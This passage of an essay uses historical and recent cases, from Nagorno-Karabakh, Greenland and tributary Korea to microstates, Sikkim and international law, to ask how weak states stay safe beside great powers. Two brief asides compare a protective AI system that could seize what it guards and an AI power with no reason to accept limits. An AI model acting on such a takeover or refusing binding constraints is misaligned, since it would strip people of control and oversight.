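Armenia and Azerbaijan both claimed Nagorno-Karabakh, a region with an Armenian majority that other governments recognised as part of Azerbaijan. Armenian forces had held it since the 1990s. In autumn 2020 Azerbaijan retook much of the territory in 44 days. Russia correctly said that its obligations did not extend to Karabakh, then arranged a ceasefire and sent about 2,000 peacekeepers.

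In September 2022 Azerbaijan attacked positions inside Armenia itself, killing about 200 soldiers. Armenia asked its Russian-led alliance, the Collective Security Treaty Organization, for military help and got a fact-finding mission. Russia was obliged to defend Armenia and had troops there, but it no longer had enough interest in doing so. Its army was busy in Ukraine, and sanctions had made trade through Azerbaijan and Turkey more valuable to Moscow. The Russian troops at Gyumri were near the Turkish border, so Azerbaijan could attack without hitting them.

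Russian peacekeepers were stationed between Azerbaijan's forces and the Armenians of Karabakh. They did not break Azerbaijan's blockade of the region's only road to Armenia, which began in December 2022, or resist when Azerbaijan attacked in September 2023. More than 100,000 people, nearly the whole Armenian population, fled within days. Armenia froze its participation in the alliance the next year.

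Stationing troops is still one of the better signs of a protector's commitment. During the Cold War, about 12,000 American, British and French soldiers stayed in West Berlin. They could not have held the city, but a Soviet attack would have killed many of them and made it very hard for their governments to stay out. Russia's peacekeepers in Nagorno-Karabakh did not deter Azerbaijan, which had good reason to believe that Moscow would not fight over them.

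### Greenland, and the protector as claimant

A protector strong enough to keep every rival out is also strong enough to take the territory itself. The same would be true of an AI system that protected humans from other AI systems. Greenland, a self-governing territory of Denmark with 56,000 people, has relied on American protection since Germany occupied Denmark. In 1941 the United States accepted responsibility for helping Greenland to maintain "its present status" (US Department of State, 1941). The two countries signed a defence agreement in 1951. Roos, writing for History.com, recounts that the first American draft of it barely mentioned Denmark, and that the chief Danish negotiator complained it read as if the Danes had practically sold the island.

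President Donald Trump demanded American ownership of Greenland from the start of his second term in 2025, and for a long time refused to rule out force. In January 2026 he threatened tariffs on eight European countries that supported Denmark. *Trump's Deal With Denmark* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that he also suggested leaving NATO. NATO's promise of mutual defense was of little use to Denmark, because the other members could not have defended Greenland against the United States, the strongest member.

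Trump dropped the tariffs and ruled out force later that month. DW (2026) reports that this came hours after Europe said it would suspend approval of a trade deal with the United States, though Trump credited a conversation with NATO's secretary-general, Mark Rutte. It is hard to know which mattered more. Annexation also offered only a modest gain, because the 1951 agreement already gave American forces wide access to the island.

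The three governments signed a new agreement on 22 September 2026. It lets the United States expand its base at Pituffik and open sites at Narsarsuaq and Mestersvig. The United States also gets a say over sensitive foreign investment (Percival, 2026, *Trump secures Greenland military deal*). The agreement has no expiry date, and the parties can change it only by mutual consent. If Greenland becomes independent, it must stay in NATO and take on the same defence obligations.

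Trump said the deal gave the United States "permanent control" over Greenland's security. The Irish Times' *Greenland and Denmark say US deal does not cede territory's sovereignty* (2026) reports that Denmark and Greenland insisted they had ceded no sovereignty. Both descriptions fit the terms. Greenland keeps its self-rule and Denmark keeps formal title, but a future Greenlandic state would begin with part of its foreign policy already settled. In terms of the earlier inequality, Denmark and Greenland increased the value to the United States of leaving the island alone.

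Greenland's parliament approved the agreement in early November. ABC News' *Danish lawmakers approve a security deal with Greenland and the US* (2026) reports that Denmark's parliament followed on 19 November by 109 votes to none, leaving only a diplomatic note to bring the agreement into force. In *Danish MPs approve Greenland security pact with US*, Bryant (2026) reports that Denmark's foreign minister said it "removes all uncertainty" over the territory but that trust in the United States needed rebuilding. That caution seems justified. The text reaffirms Danish sovereignty, but the United States had already promised in 1941 to preserve Greenland's status. More bases would also make a later seizure easier, although Greenland's 56,000 people could hardly have resisted one before. Denmark had shown its loyalty through its losses in Afghanistan, but the United States still claimed its territory.

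### Why Finland and Sweden still joined NATO

Finland and Sweden stayed outside NATO for three decades after the Cold War. They applied together in May 2022, three months after Russia's full invasion of Ukraine. Finland joined in April 2023 and Sweden in March 2024.

Russia's invasion of Ukraine made Finland and Sweden think a Russian attack on them was more likely. In the earlier example, a greater risk of attack is what makes close ties worth their drawbacks. NATO countries armed Ukraine but would not fight for it, because it was a partner and not a member, and Finland and Sweden were then partners too. The European Union's treaty already obliged its members to help one another against armed aggression, but the EU had no joint command or American forces to back that promise. Russia had also demanded in December 2021 that NATO stop admitting new members, so Finland and Sweden might have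 lost the chance to join if they had waited.

NATO membership also brings obligations. Finland and Sweden must now help to defend the Baltic states, and Finland's border with Russia, about 1,340 kilometres long, became a NATO border. Both countries accepted a greater risk of entrapment to reduce the risk of having to fight alone, as Finland had to in 1939.

NATO's newer members have not treated the alliance's promise of defence as a substitute for their own forces. Finland kept conscription and can mobilise about 280,000 soldiers. IGCC notes that Poland, an older member, raised its military budget by 60 per cent after Russia invaded Ukraine, despite an American pledge to defend every inch of NATO territory. *International reputation and alliance portfolios* warns that a state that arms less because it has an unreliable ally may be more vulnerable than if it had no ally.

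Trump's tariff threat over Greenland covered both Finland and Sweden, less than two years after Sweden had joined NATO, but neither left the alliance. Similarly, The Strategist's *Australia and Japan are stewards of a wavering order* finds that America's core allies doubt its reliability but are not turning to hedging. For a country next to Russia, an unreliable protector can still be better than none, if the protector does not want the country for itself.

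## Giving up rank or foreign policy to keep self-rule

Greenland kept its self-rule in 2026 by letting the United States decide part of its foreign policy. Weak states have made bargains like this for centuries. Korean and Vietnamese kings accepted a lower rank than China's emperor and mostly ran their own countries. Several of today's smallest states leave their defence, and sometimes part of their diplomacy, to a larger neighbour.

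### What a tributary king owed and received

"Tribute system" is a modern term. *Comforting fictions*, an article by the historian Kirk Larsen, points out that neither Chinese nor Koreans had a word for it at the time. But dealings between the two countries followed a pattern. The Korean king sent envoys with gifts to the Chinese capital, where they knelt and touched their heads to the ground before the emperor. A new king asked for investiture, or formal confirmation in office, which Chinese envoys travelled to Korea to grant. He held the title of king because in theory there could be only one emperor. Korea also dated its letters to China by the Chinese calendar, which counted years from the start of the emperor's reign, so writing the date acknowledged him as legitimate.

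In return, foreign rulers received official recognition and profitable trade, according to *Hegemon and Instability* (2022). Recognition mattered most to a ruler who had just seized the throne and had rivals at home. The emperor might also send troops if another power attacked.

The Chinese court left most other matters to Korea. It did not collect Korea's taxes or appoint its officials, and neither side kept an embassy in the other's capital. In 1871 the Chinese foreign office exaggerated when it told a foreign government that China had never interfered in Korea's politics, religion or laws.

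### Korea under the Ming and the Qing

In its first century, China's Ming dynasty (1368–1644) demanded so much gold and silver from Korea that Koreans melted down Buddhist statues to pay. It also demanded boys to serve as eunuchs and girls for the imperial harem, and imprisoned Koreans for writing letters it found offensive. *Comforting fictions* dates the end of these demands to 1479.

In 1592 Japan's ruler, Toyotomi Hideyoshi, invaded Korea on the way to attacking Ming China. The Ming sent tens of thousands of soldiers to Korea, partly to keep the war away from their own border, and the Japanese withdrew in 1598. But Ming officers ignored the Korean king, their soldiers ravaged the countryside, and their negotiators disregarded Korean interests in talks with Japan.

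The rescue also left the Korean court feeling indebted to the declining Ming dynasty, while the Manchus, a people to Korea's north, were growing stronger. King Kwanghae wanted to stay on good terms with both powers and cited an earlier Korean kingdom that had paid tribute to two empires at once. His officials insisted on sending an army to help the Ming, and the Manchus destroyed it in 1619. Four years later a court faction deposed him.

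The Manchus invaded Korea in 1627 and again, after proclaiming the Qing dynasty, in the winter of 1636–37. King Injo had to prostrate himself before their ruler, break with the Ming and hand over two princes as hostages. The invaders also took thousands of prisoners, many of whom never returned.

After the Qing captured Beijing in 1644, they released the princes, and relations soon became routine. Korea sent at least one mission every year and otherwise governed itself until the late nineteenth century. Most educated Koreans regarded the Manchus as barbarians. They kept using Ming dates in private papers that no Qing envoy would see, and one king repeatedly planned an attack on the Qing but never launched it.

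The Qing probably relaxed because Korea had become harmless. In 1636 Korea was a Ming ally behind the Manchus' lines. After the Ming fell, Korea had no other great power to side with.

This changed when Japan and the Western powers began competing for influence in Korea. In 1882 the Qing sent 3,000 soldiers to put down a mutiny in Seoul. The soldiers carried off the king's father to China and occupied the capital for three years. Qing officials then lived in Korea permanently, lent its government money and helped run its customs service. Korea kept sending tribute for another decade, so the ceremonies hardly changed while China took far more control. Japan defeated China in 1895 and annexed Korea in 1910.

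### Vietnam and Ryukyu

Vietnam sent tribute to Ming China even after defeating it. The Ming had conquered the country in 1407 and made it a Chinese province, saying they were punishing a usurper who had overthrown the Trần dynasty. Lê Lợi, a landowner, led a revolt from 1418 and had beaten the Ming armies by the end of 1427. He then sent envoys with gifts and asked the Ming to recognise a supposed Trần heir as king. This let the emperor withdraw while claiming to have restored the rightful dynasty. Lê Lợi soon took the throne himself, and in the 1430s the Ming invested his son as king.

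Similarly, in 1789 the Vietnamese ruler Nguyễn Huệ routed a Qing army that had occupied Hanoi to restore a deposed king. He then apologised to the Qing emperor, who invested him as king the same year.

Vietnamese rulers called themselves kings when writing to China and emperors at home. In 1802 the founder of a new dynasty asked the Qing for recognition and wanted to call his country Nam Việt. The Qing objected because an ancient kingdom of that name had included part of southern China, and they reversed the words to make Việt Nam. Baldanza's *Ming China and Vietnam* begins with this episode.

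Vietnam gave up very little by making these concessions, while another war would have badly hurt both sides. Hui, in *East Asia's Uneasy Long Peace in Historical Perspective*, argues that Chinese dynasties learned from experience that campaigns in Korea or Vietnam could bankrupt the treasury and drive peasants to revolt. On this account, Vietnam's tribute worked because Vietnam had first shown that it could make occupation fail. The ceremony then gave the Chinese court a dignified way to stop trying to occupy Vietnam.

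Ryukyu, an island kingdom between Japan and Taiwan, had no such strength. It had paid tribute to China since 1372. In 1609 the Satsuma domain of southern Japan invaded, took the king prisoner and annexed the northern islands. Ming China did not allow direct trade with Japan, but Ryukyu's tribute missions could bring Chinese goods to Satsuma, so Satsuma returned the king to his throne. When Chinese envoys came to invest a new king, the Japanese officials in Ryukyu stayed out of sight.

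The kingdom therefore survived for more than two and a half centuries as a subordinate of both China and Satsuma. It was more useful to Satsuma as a kingdom than as a province, because the Chinese court would not have traded with a province of Japan. Japan no longer needed the kingdom as a go-between after it opened official relations with China in 1871, and its new government wanted clear borders that Western powers would respect. The government ordered Ryukyu to stop sending tribute to China in 1875. In 1879 it removed the king and made the islands the prefecture of Okinawa, and China protested but did not fight.

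### Did hierarchy keep the peace?

The political scientist David Kang thinks the tributary order prevented wars. He describes it as a stable hierarchy in which cultural achievement counted as much as economic or military strength. His book *East Asia Before the West* (2010) covers 1368 to 1841 and focuses on China and three states that had borrowed heavily from Chinese civilisation, Korea, Vietnam and Japan. He counts only two major wars among the four, the Ming conquest of Vietnam and Hideyoshi's invasion of Korea.

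For *Measuring War in Early Modern East Asia, 1368-1841*, Kang, Shaw and Fu (2016) compiled more than 1,100 entries on war and other violence from Chinese and Korean sources. They conclude that relations among the states shaped by Chinese culture were unusually peaceful. They attribute this to a shared belief in a Confucian hierarchy rather than to China's greater power alone. In that hierarchy, the senior party owed benevolence and the junior party owed loyalty.

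China was not peaceful towards everyone. Turchin notes in *Pax Sinica*, his review of Kang's book, that the book also records more than 250 conflicts on China's frontiers, many with the peoples of the steppe. Victoria Hui objected in an abstract for an IROWS workshop at the University of California, Riverside, that Asia looks peaceful only "by definitional fiat". If most political entities do not count as states, wars against them do not count as wars between states.

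The worst of the excluded cases is the destruction of the Dzungars, a Mongol people with a large empire in Central Asia. They had fought the Qing for decades over Mongolia and Tibet. In 1755 the Qing conquered them with the help of a Dzungar prince, Amursana. He soon rebelled, and the emperor ordered a war of extermination. The nineteenth-century Chinese scholar Wei Yuan estimated that Qing troops killed 30 per cent of the Dzungars, smallpox killed 40 per cent, and another 20 per cent fled.

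A theory about states with a shared culture can reasonably leave out wars with outsiders, but Kang's line between insiders and outsiders is hard to draw consistently. His book lists the Manchu invasions of Korea among the major wars of the period, yet leaves them out of the count because the Manchus were not a "Sinicized" state. By the second invasion, the Manchus had founded a dynasty, modelled their government partly on China's and demanded tribute. The list also omits the Qing invasion of Vietnam in 1788, which involved two of the four Sinicized states.

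Two wars in almost five centuries is also less surprising because four states make six possible pairs, and only two of those, China with Korea and China with Vietnam, shared a land border. Europe had dozens of neighbouring states that could fight one another.

Even if relations were unusually peaceful, shared culture may not be the reason. According to *Comforting fictions*, Korea came closest to the tributary ideal under the Qing, the dynasty that Koreans most despised. The article treats Confucian language as a polite cover for coercion, and argues that both sides had reasons to insist on using it. Kang could answer that Koreans respected the hierarchy but thought the wrong people were at the top. But fear of another invasion explains the yearly missions at least as well. Perdue (2015), in *The Tenacious Tributary System*, goes further and denies that there was a single system. Perdue describes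 a mixture of trade, force, diplomacy and ritual that each of China's neighbours interpreted in its own way.

The evidence supports a weaker claim than Kang's. After 1427 no ruler of China made Korea or Vietnam a province, although several could have raised an army to try. Shared rituals made it easier to end wars and avoid quarrels over status, but the failed occupation of Vietnam and the lack of a rival great power probably did more to keep China from invading.

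### Microstates and their treaties

No state pays tribute in this sense today, but some still give a larger state powers that governments usually keep. In *Microstates as Modern Protected States* (2014), the political scientist Zbigniew Dumieński defined microstates by this arrangement instead of by population, as sovereign states that have chosen to hand certain powers to a larger state in return for benign protection of their political and economic viability. This choice distinguishes them from colonial protectorates, which stronger states usually imposed.

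Liechtenstein, with about 40,000 people, fits the definition best. It had a customs union with Austria until Austria-Hungary collapsed, then signed a customs treaty with Switzerland in 1923. Swiss customs law applies in Liechtenstein, which also uses the Swiss franc. Switzerland represents Liechtenstein in countries where Liechtenstein has no embassy. Liechtenstein abolished its army in 1868, and no treaty obliges the Swiss to defend it.

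Liechtenstein still makes its own foreign policy. In December 1992 Swiss voters rejected the European Economic Area, which extends the EU's single market to some non-members. A week later Liechtenstein's voters approved it. Switzerland could easily have insisted that Liechtenstein follow its lead, but it agreed to amend their customs treaty, and Liechtenstein joined in 1995 without leaving the customs union.

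France has pressed Monaco harder. In a 1918 treaty, France guaranteed Monaco's independence and Monaco promised to use its sovereignty in line with French political, military and economic interests. France had to approve any heir to the throne, and if the throne fell vacant, Monaco would become a French protectorate. In 1962 French customs officers set up checks on the border because President Charles de Gaulle wanted to stop French citizens from avoiding tax by living in Monaco. Monaco gave way the next year, and most French citizens who move there still pay French income tax.

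A new treaty in 2002 removed France's veto over Monaco's succession and the threat of a protectorate. By then Monaco had been a member of the United Nations for nine years, and France had little to fear from whoever ruled it. Monaco must still keep its foreign policy consistent with France's fundamental interests.

The Marshall Islands, Micronesia and Palau are former American trust territories in the Pacific. Each has a Compact of Free Association, which gives the United States full responsibility for its defence and the right to keep other countries' armed forces out. The islanders can live and work in the United States without a visa, and in 2024 Congress approved $7.1 billion for the three countries over 20 years. The three countries conduct their own diplomacy, and as of 2024 Palau and the Marshall Islands recognised Taiwan while Micronesia recognised China. But they may not do anything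 the United States judges incompatible with its duty to defend them.

| State | Defence | Foreign policy | Currency | Changing or leaving the arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liechtenstein | No army and no protector bound by treaty | Its own, with Swiss help abroad | Swiss franc | Either side can end the customs treaty with a year's notice |
| Monaco | France | Its own, consistent with France's fundamental interests | Euro | Renegotiated with France in 2002 |
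| Marshall Islands, Micronesia and Palau | United States | Their own, within limits set by American defence needs | US dollar | Each can end its compact, but separate agreements preserve American military rights |
| Cook Islands | New Zealand | Its own, with consultation on defence and security | New Zealand dollar | Full independence needs two-thirds of parliament and two-thirds of voters |

The right to leave is strongest where the larger state has least at stake. Switzerland would lose almost nothing if Liechtenstein left the customs union. The United States wants to keep rivals out of a large area of the Pacific, so it made sure its military rights would outlast the rest of the compacts. Dumieński's "choice" is therefore a matter of degree. The Pacific states were poor and already under American administration when they voted for their compacts.

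### The Cook Islands and the limits of consultation

The Cook Islands, with about 15,000 people, has governed itself in free association with New Zealand since 1965. New Zealand is the great power in this relationship, though not by most measures. Under its Cook Islands Constitution Act of 1964, New Zealand kept responsibility for the islands' external affairs and defence, to be exercised after the two prime ministers had consulted. In practice the Cook Islands came to run its own diplomacy, and the two governments had not defined how much they had to consult each other.

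In February 2025 the Cook Islands signed a partnership with China that covered infrastructure, maritime affairs and seabed minerals. New Zealand, which had been asking for details for months and considered the consultation inadequate, paused part of its funding to the islands. According to CSIS's *A Union Restored* (2026), the paused funding had reached almost NZ$30 million by late 2025, more than a tenth of the islands' annual budget.

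The two governments signed a new agreement on 1 April 2026, and New Zealand restored the money. Under the *Declaration on Defence and Security between New Zealand and the Cook Islands* (2026), the Cook Islands must give early notice of anything that either side thinks could affect New Zealand's responsibility for defence and security. It must also ask New Zealand first when it wants help with security, which here includes ports, airports, banking, energy and telecommunications. Neither government may make agreements with others that would compromise these commitments.

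The defence and security declaration between the Cook Islands and New Zealand contains no veto, although 1News' *China out, NZ back in as new deal struck with Cook Islands* (2026) reported that New Zealand could now veto anything it considered a security threat. The Cook Islands Prime Minister's Office stressed in *Cook Islands and New Zealand sign declaration on defence and security* (2026) that the declaration is not legally binding and leaves the constitution unchanged. New Zealand's foreign minister, Winston Peters, nevertheless expected it to put "massive limitations" on the deals with China, while the Cook Islands' prime minister, Mark Brown, told parliament there that the relationship with New Zealand did not define the limits of the islands' engagement with the world.

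New Zealand's power over the Cook Islands comes more from its money and the citizenship it grants than from the wording of their agreement. The Cook Islands government had just lost a tenth of its budget, so it had good reason to accept a broad duty to consult. Cook Islanders are also New Zealand citizens, and few would want to give that up for full independence.

The dispute may still have helped the islands by showing that other powers wanted closer ties with them. On 1 September 2026 the United States and New Zealand promised to rebuild a port on Penrhyn, one of the northern atolls. Reuters' *New Zealand, US to fund Cook Islands port upgrade* (2026) puts the American share at $50 million and New Zealand's at NZ$17.5 million, and describes the project as part of a Western effort to counter China. But the money came after the Cook Islands had accepted limits on its dealings with China, and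 its government cannot be sure that approaching Beijing again would bring a port instead of another funding cut.

### Why Bhutan survived and Sikkim did not

Bhutan and Sikkim are neighbours in the Himalayas, between India and Tibet. Both were Buddhist monarchies that had deferred to Britain, and both made treaties with India after it became independent. Bhutan agreed in 1949 to be guided by India's advice in foreign policy, and India promised not to interfere in Bhutan's internal affairs. Sikkim's treaty of 1950 went further, making it an Indian protectorate and giving India control of its defence, diplomacy and communications.

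Sikkim's ruler, the Chogyal, wanted a looser treaty and more recognition abroad, which worried India after its border war with China in 1962. He was also weak at home. Most of his subjects were of Nepali descent, but the electoral system favoured the Bhutia and Lepcha minority. After a disputed election in 1973, protests broke out and India took over the administration. An opposition party that wanted closer ties with India won 31 of 32 seats in 1974.

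In April 1975 Indian troops disarmed the palace guard of the Chogyal, Sikkim's king. Five days later Sikkim held a referendum on abolishing the monarchy and joining India, and the official result was 59,637 to 1,496 in favour. Sikkim became an Indian state in May. The haste and the presence of Indian troops make the margin hard to trust, though many Sikkimese wanted to be rid of the Chogyal. Joining India may have given some of them more say in their government than they had before.

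Bhutan avoided both of the Chogyal's problems. It stayed close to India on foreign policy and did not open diplomatic relations with China. It also gained international recognition by joining the United Nations in 1971 with India's help, so annexing it would have meant removing a member state. By 2007, decades of reliable behaviour had made Bhutan's duty to follow India's advice unnecessary, and India agreed to a new treaty that dropped it.

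Sikkim's fate also made Bhutan's rulers fear that their own Nepali-speaking minority would turn against the monarchy. To secure the state, they tightened the citizenship rules in the late 1980s and imposed the dress and customs of the north. Protests and repression followed, and around 100,000 people fled or were forced out, most of them to camps in Nepal.

Bhutan differed from Sikkim in several ways, so we cannot determine from these two cases which difference saved it. India could also act more freely in Sikkim because the 1950 treaty had already put it in charge of Sikkim's defence and external relations. Foreign governments had little standing to object to what India did in a protectorate.

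### What makes a great power settle for deference

In the first section's example, a deferential neighbour was worth 40 to the great power and conquest was worth 25. Several things can eliminate this 15-point margin even if the small state keeps deferring.

One is an easier occupation. In the example, the burden of occupation reduced the value of conquest to the great power by 25. If many of the inhabitants would welcome annexation, as in Sikkim, the reduction might be only 5. Conquest would then be worth 45, more than the 40 the great power gets from deference. Vietnam was at the other extreme, because the Ming had learned from 20 years of revolt how hard it would be to rule. A government that defers abroad therefore needs enough support at home that nobody important would rather be ruled by the great power.

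A rival can have the same effect, as it did for the buffer state in the first section. If losing the small state to a rival is again worth −40 to the great power, and the probability of that is p, the small state's independence is worth 40 − 80p to the great power. This falls below 25 once p exceeds about 19 per cent. The Qing tolerated Korean self-rule for two centuries when no rival was near, but sent in troops and officials when several appeared. New Zealand accepted vague rules on consultation until the Cook Islands signed an agreement with China. Neither Korea nor the Cook Islands had renounced its senior partner, but the senior partner now had more to lose if the smaller state proved unreliable.

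Whether this strategy works also depends on what the great power wants. Chinese emperors wanted acknowledgement of their rank and a quiet border, and the United States wants its rivals kept out of the islands' waters. A small state can grant these without giving up its courts, schools or elections. Such concessions cannot satisfy a great power that wants the small state's farmland for settlers or regards the small state's people as part of its own nation.

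Deference also does nothing to make the great power keep its side of the bargain. Korea's relationship with China rested on custom, and when the Qing began to interfere, no treaty barred them from doing so. India did promise Sikkim internal autonomy in a treaty, but only India was able to enforce it.

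## Binding the strong by institutions and law

Binding means tying a great power to rules or institutions so that it has more to lose by coercing others. India might have found it harder to break its promise to Sikkim if other states had been party to the agreement. Binding shares an aim with transcending, which the small German states tried in 1785, but relies on permanent bodies to keep the rules in force after a crisis. A great power can usually get its way without such rules, so it needs a reason to accept them.

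### Why a dominant state might accept limits

The best-known answer comes from *After Victory* (Ikenberry 2000), which compares the order Britain helped build after 1815 with those the United States proposed after the two world wars.

1. A major war destroys the old rules and leaves one state far stronger than the rest. It can dominate the others, go home and leave them to their quarrels, or build an order that they accept.
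2. Domination is expensive, because the strong state must keep threatening and bribing the others. States that have accepted a set of rules mostly comply without this.
3. The strong state expects its lead to shrink. It gives up some gains now in return for rules that will still favour it when it is weaker.
4. Weaker states fear that the strong state will dominate or abandon them. They accept its lead if institutions make its conduct predictable and give them a say.
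5. The limits must be believable. Leaving the institutions has to be costly, and it helps if the strong state is a democracy, because other governments can follow its debates and lobby its officials.

The result resembles a constitution. The losers of an election accept defeat because the winners cannot use their victory to take everything.

The argument depends heavily on the third premise. Suppose a dominant state could take 80 in each of two periods by coercion but would use up 20 of that on enforcement, for a net gain of 60. Under agreed rules it would gain 50 per period and have nothing to enforce. If it declined before the second period, its gain in that period would be only 20 without rules but 40 with them. If p is the probability of decline, coercion is worth 120 − 40p over the two periods and rules are worth 100 − 10p, so the state does better with rules only if p is above two-thirds.

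A strong state that doesn't expect to decline can still have reason to bind itself if enforcing its will takes enough resources. If enforcement took 35 instead of 20, rules would be the better choice at any value of p. But a state that expected to stay ahead for good and could enforce its will with few resources, as an AI power might, would have neither reason to bind itself.

Ikenberry thinks the settlement after 1945 fits the model best. In 1815 Britain dealt with autocrats such as Tsar Alexander, whose erratic personal diplomacy made lasting commitments hard. After the First World War a bargain was within reach, but President Woodrow Wilson mishandled it. By 1945 the United States had a larger lead in power, and its main partners in Western Europe were democracies.

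Even in the institutions it helped build after 1945, the United States bound itself selectively. It kept a veto in the UN Security Council and the largest share of votes in the International Monetary Fund. It joined a multilateral alliance in Western Europe, where it wanted a great deal from its allies. It wanted less from its Asian allies and signed separate treaties with them, so each had to bargain with it alone. Weak states get the firmest limits on a strong state's power where that state most needs their cooperation.

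### What rules give the weaker side

Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, has the same vote in the UN General Assembly as India. Long notes that small states hold majorities in most global and regional organisations. But most Assembly resolutions are only recommendations, so these votes seldom stop a great power.

Votes matter more in the European Union, where many decisions become law. Foreign policy and tax decisions still require unanimity, so a small member can block one decision to seek concessions on another. In September 2020 Cyprus held up sanctions on Belarus, though it had no quarrel with Belarus, to get a firmer EU position on Turkish drilling in waters that Cyprus claims. It let the sanctions through in early October, after EU leaders agreed on a warning to Turkey.

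Most other EU decisions need the support of 55 per cent of member states, representing 65 per cent of the population. A small state cannot block these decisions alone and has too few officials to follow every proposal. Small states therefore tend to concentrate on a few subjects, look for allies, and take their case early to the European Commission, which drafts EU laws. Open procedures help them because a small delegation can see when a decision is coming and whom it has to persuade.

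Membership can also turn a bilateral dispute into a collective one. When the United Kingdom left the EU, Ireland wanted the border with Northern Ireland to stay open. In direct talks, Ireland, with 5 million people, would have faced a country of 67 million. The other members insisted that Britain address the border before they would discuss trade, and the withdrawal agreement of 2019 kept the border open.

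Larger members do not always accept the discipline they impose on smaller ones. Portugal cut its spending after breaching the EU's limit on budget deficits in 2001. When France and Germany breached it, EU finance ministers suspended the disciplinary procedure against them in November 2003.

### Latin America's campaign against intervention

Latin American governments had no such institutions when they began trying to stop the United States from sending troops into the region. In 1900 average income per head was $1,495 in the United States and $220 in Latin America, and the Latin American governments were unlikely to find a military ally outside the region. *Soft balancing in the Americas* (Friedman and Long, 2015) calls their campaign "soft balancing", which means restraining a dominant state through diplomacy, law and institutions instead of arms.

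The campaign began with debt, because great powers often sent warships to collect money owed to their citizens. In 1868 the Argentine jurist Carlos Calvo argued that foreign investors should have to use the local courts. When Germany, Britain and Italy attacked Venezuelan ports over unpaid loans in 1902, Argentina's foreign minister, Luis María Drago, asked the United States to support an absolute ban on such interventions. President Theodore Roosevelt instead claimed that the United States had a right to police the hemisphere.

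At the Hague peace conference of 1907, the American delegation won support for a weaker rule, which still let a creditor use force if the debtor refused arbitration or ignored the result. Argentina and at least ten other Latin American states recorded reservations. Several countries then wrote Calvo's principle into their constitutions or their contracts with foreign companies, which they could do without American consent.

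The United States itself launched a series of inter-American conferences in 1889, and these gave its critics a regular audience. At the 1928 conference in Havana, the head of the Argentine delegation walked out after the American delegate refused to discuss intervention. Even some dictators who usually deferred to Washington joined the protest. Herbert Hoover heard similar complaints on a ten-week tour as president-elect. Soon after taking office, he said the United States should not use force to protect its citizens' contracts. The United States accepted a treaty ban on intervention with reservations in 1933 and without them in 1936.

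Latin American pressure was only one cause of this change. The Depression made occupations harder to afford, rebels in Haiti and Nicaragua had made them difficult, and friendly dictators now protected American interests in much of the Caribbean. Friedman and Long accept these causes but argue that historians have neglected the decades of diplomatic pressure. Mexico tested the new policy in 1938 by nationalising foreign oil companies. President Franklin Roosevelt settled for negotiated compensation, though with a world war approaching he also had good reason to keep Mexico friendly.

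The United States broke the rule when it thought more was at stake. The CIA helped overthrow Guatemala's government in 1954, and American troops landed in the Dominican Republic in 1965. The rule may have been one reason the United States tried to hide its part in the Guatemalan coup.

### Nicaragua in court and Kuwait at war

In the early 1980s the United States armed the Contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government, and the CIA mined Nicaraguan harbours. Nicaragua sued at the International Court of Justice on 9 April 1984. Three days earlier the United States had tried to exclude Central American disputes from the court's jurisdiction, but the court held it to its earlier promise to give six months' notice. The United States then stopped taking part in the case. In June 1986 the court ruled that the United States had unlawfully used force and intervened in Nicaragua, and that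 it owed reparations.

The United States never paid. It vetoed a Security Council resolution calling for compliance, and Congress approved another $100 million for the Contras that year. The General Assembly backed the judgment by 94 votes to 3. Congress ended military aid to the Contras in 1988, but probably more because of a Central American peace plan and a scandal over secret arms sales to Iran than because of the judgment. In 1991 a new Nicaraguan government, friendly to Washington, dropped the case. Nobody could make the United States obey the judgment, but Nicaragua had gained sympathy and a statement of the law that lawyers still cite.

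Kuwait recovered its independence and all its territory because great powers chose to fight for it. Iraq invaded on 2 August 1990 and announced six days later that it was annexing the country. The Security Council demanded withdrawal on the day of the invasion, soon imposed sanctions, and authorised force in November. An American-led coalition drove Iraq out by the end of February 1991.

The law made this coalition easier to assemble because it gave Arab governments a reason to fight another Arab state and gave the Soviet Union, which had long armed Iraq, a reason to stand aside. But the United States sent more than 500,000 troops largely because it did not want Iraq to control Kuwait's oil and threaten Saudi Arabia's. East Timor had no such importance. When Indonesia, a Cold War partner of the United States, invaded it in December 1975, the Security Council called for withdrawal within weeks,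 but Indonesia stayed until 1999.

### The norm against taking territory

Iraq broke the rule against taking territory by force, one of the most widely accepted in international politics. The political scientist Mark Zacher calculated that territory changed hands in about 80 per cent of territorial wars between 1648 and 1945, but in only about 30 per cent between 1946 and 2000. Fazal likewise found that conquest almost never eliminated a state after 1945, although nuclear weapons and American power may explain part of the change.

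In 2020, Dan Altman used a fuller list of cases and found that attempts to take parts of states had remained far more common than earlier studies suggested. A state now tends to seize a small, thinly populated or ungarrisoned place and hope that the owner will not go to war over it. China did this in the mid-1990s at Mischief Reef, which the Philippines also claims. The norm therefore seems to protect a small state's existence better than its outlying territory.

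Russia challenged the norm on a much larger scale in 2022, when it invaded Ukraine and declared four Ukrainian regions part of Russia. That October the General Assembly rejected the annexation by 143 votes to 5. In February 2025 the United States, which had been the norm's main enforcer, voted against a resolution supporting Ukraine's territorial integrity. The resolution passed with only 93 votes, though its text differed from the 2022 one, so the totals are not strictly comparable. By then the United States was also demanding Greenland from an ally. Sanctions and Western weapons have inflicted heavy losses on Russia, which may discourage imitators, but much less so if Russia keeps the land.

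### Do institutions only reflect power?

Realists conclude that institutions last only as long as they suit the powerful. Glaser (2019) argues that binding fails when the stakes are high, which is when weak states need it most. A great power that breaks an agreement damages its reputation and may lose future cooperation. But governments tend to discount future losses, and a large enough gain outweighs them.

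In the first section's example, conquering the small state was worth 25 to the great power and leaving it independent was worth 15. If a treaty made other states' reactions 15 worse for the great power, conquest would be worth only 10 and the small state would be safe. If a coming war then made the territory worth 20 more, conquest would be worth 30 and the treaty would no longer protect the small state.

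Glaser's best historical evidence comes from Western Europe after the Second World War. Britain and France doubted that a purely European institution could restrain a rearmed West Germany, so they wanted American power on the continent. Depending on the United States was risky too, but they feared the Soviet Union more and saw little sign that the Americans wanted to exploit them. In this account, their reading of American intentions reassured them, which no institution could have done by itself.

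One reply is that rules can outlast the interests that produced them. Many realists expected NATO to weaken once the Soviet Union was gone, but it took in new members. Ikenberry (1998), in *Institutions, Strategic Restraint, and the Persistence of American Postwar Order*, credits binding institutions and American restraint for NATO's survival. A realist could answer that Europeans still wanted protection in case Russia became dangerous again.

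Africa is a clearer example. European empires drew most of its borders for their own purposes, and in 1964 most of the independent African states agreed to keep them. Annexation has been rare there since, although Morocco took most of Western Sahara.

The realist objection is strong when a state's existence is at stake, but most disputes are over smaller matters. A great power that would break a treaty to win a war may still keep one on fishing rights or tariffs, and then the small state does not have to defend each of these interests alone.

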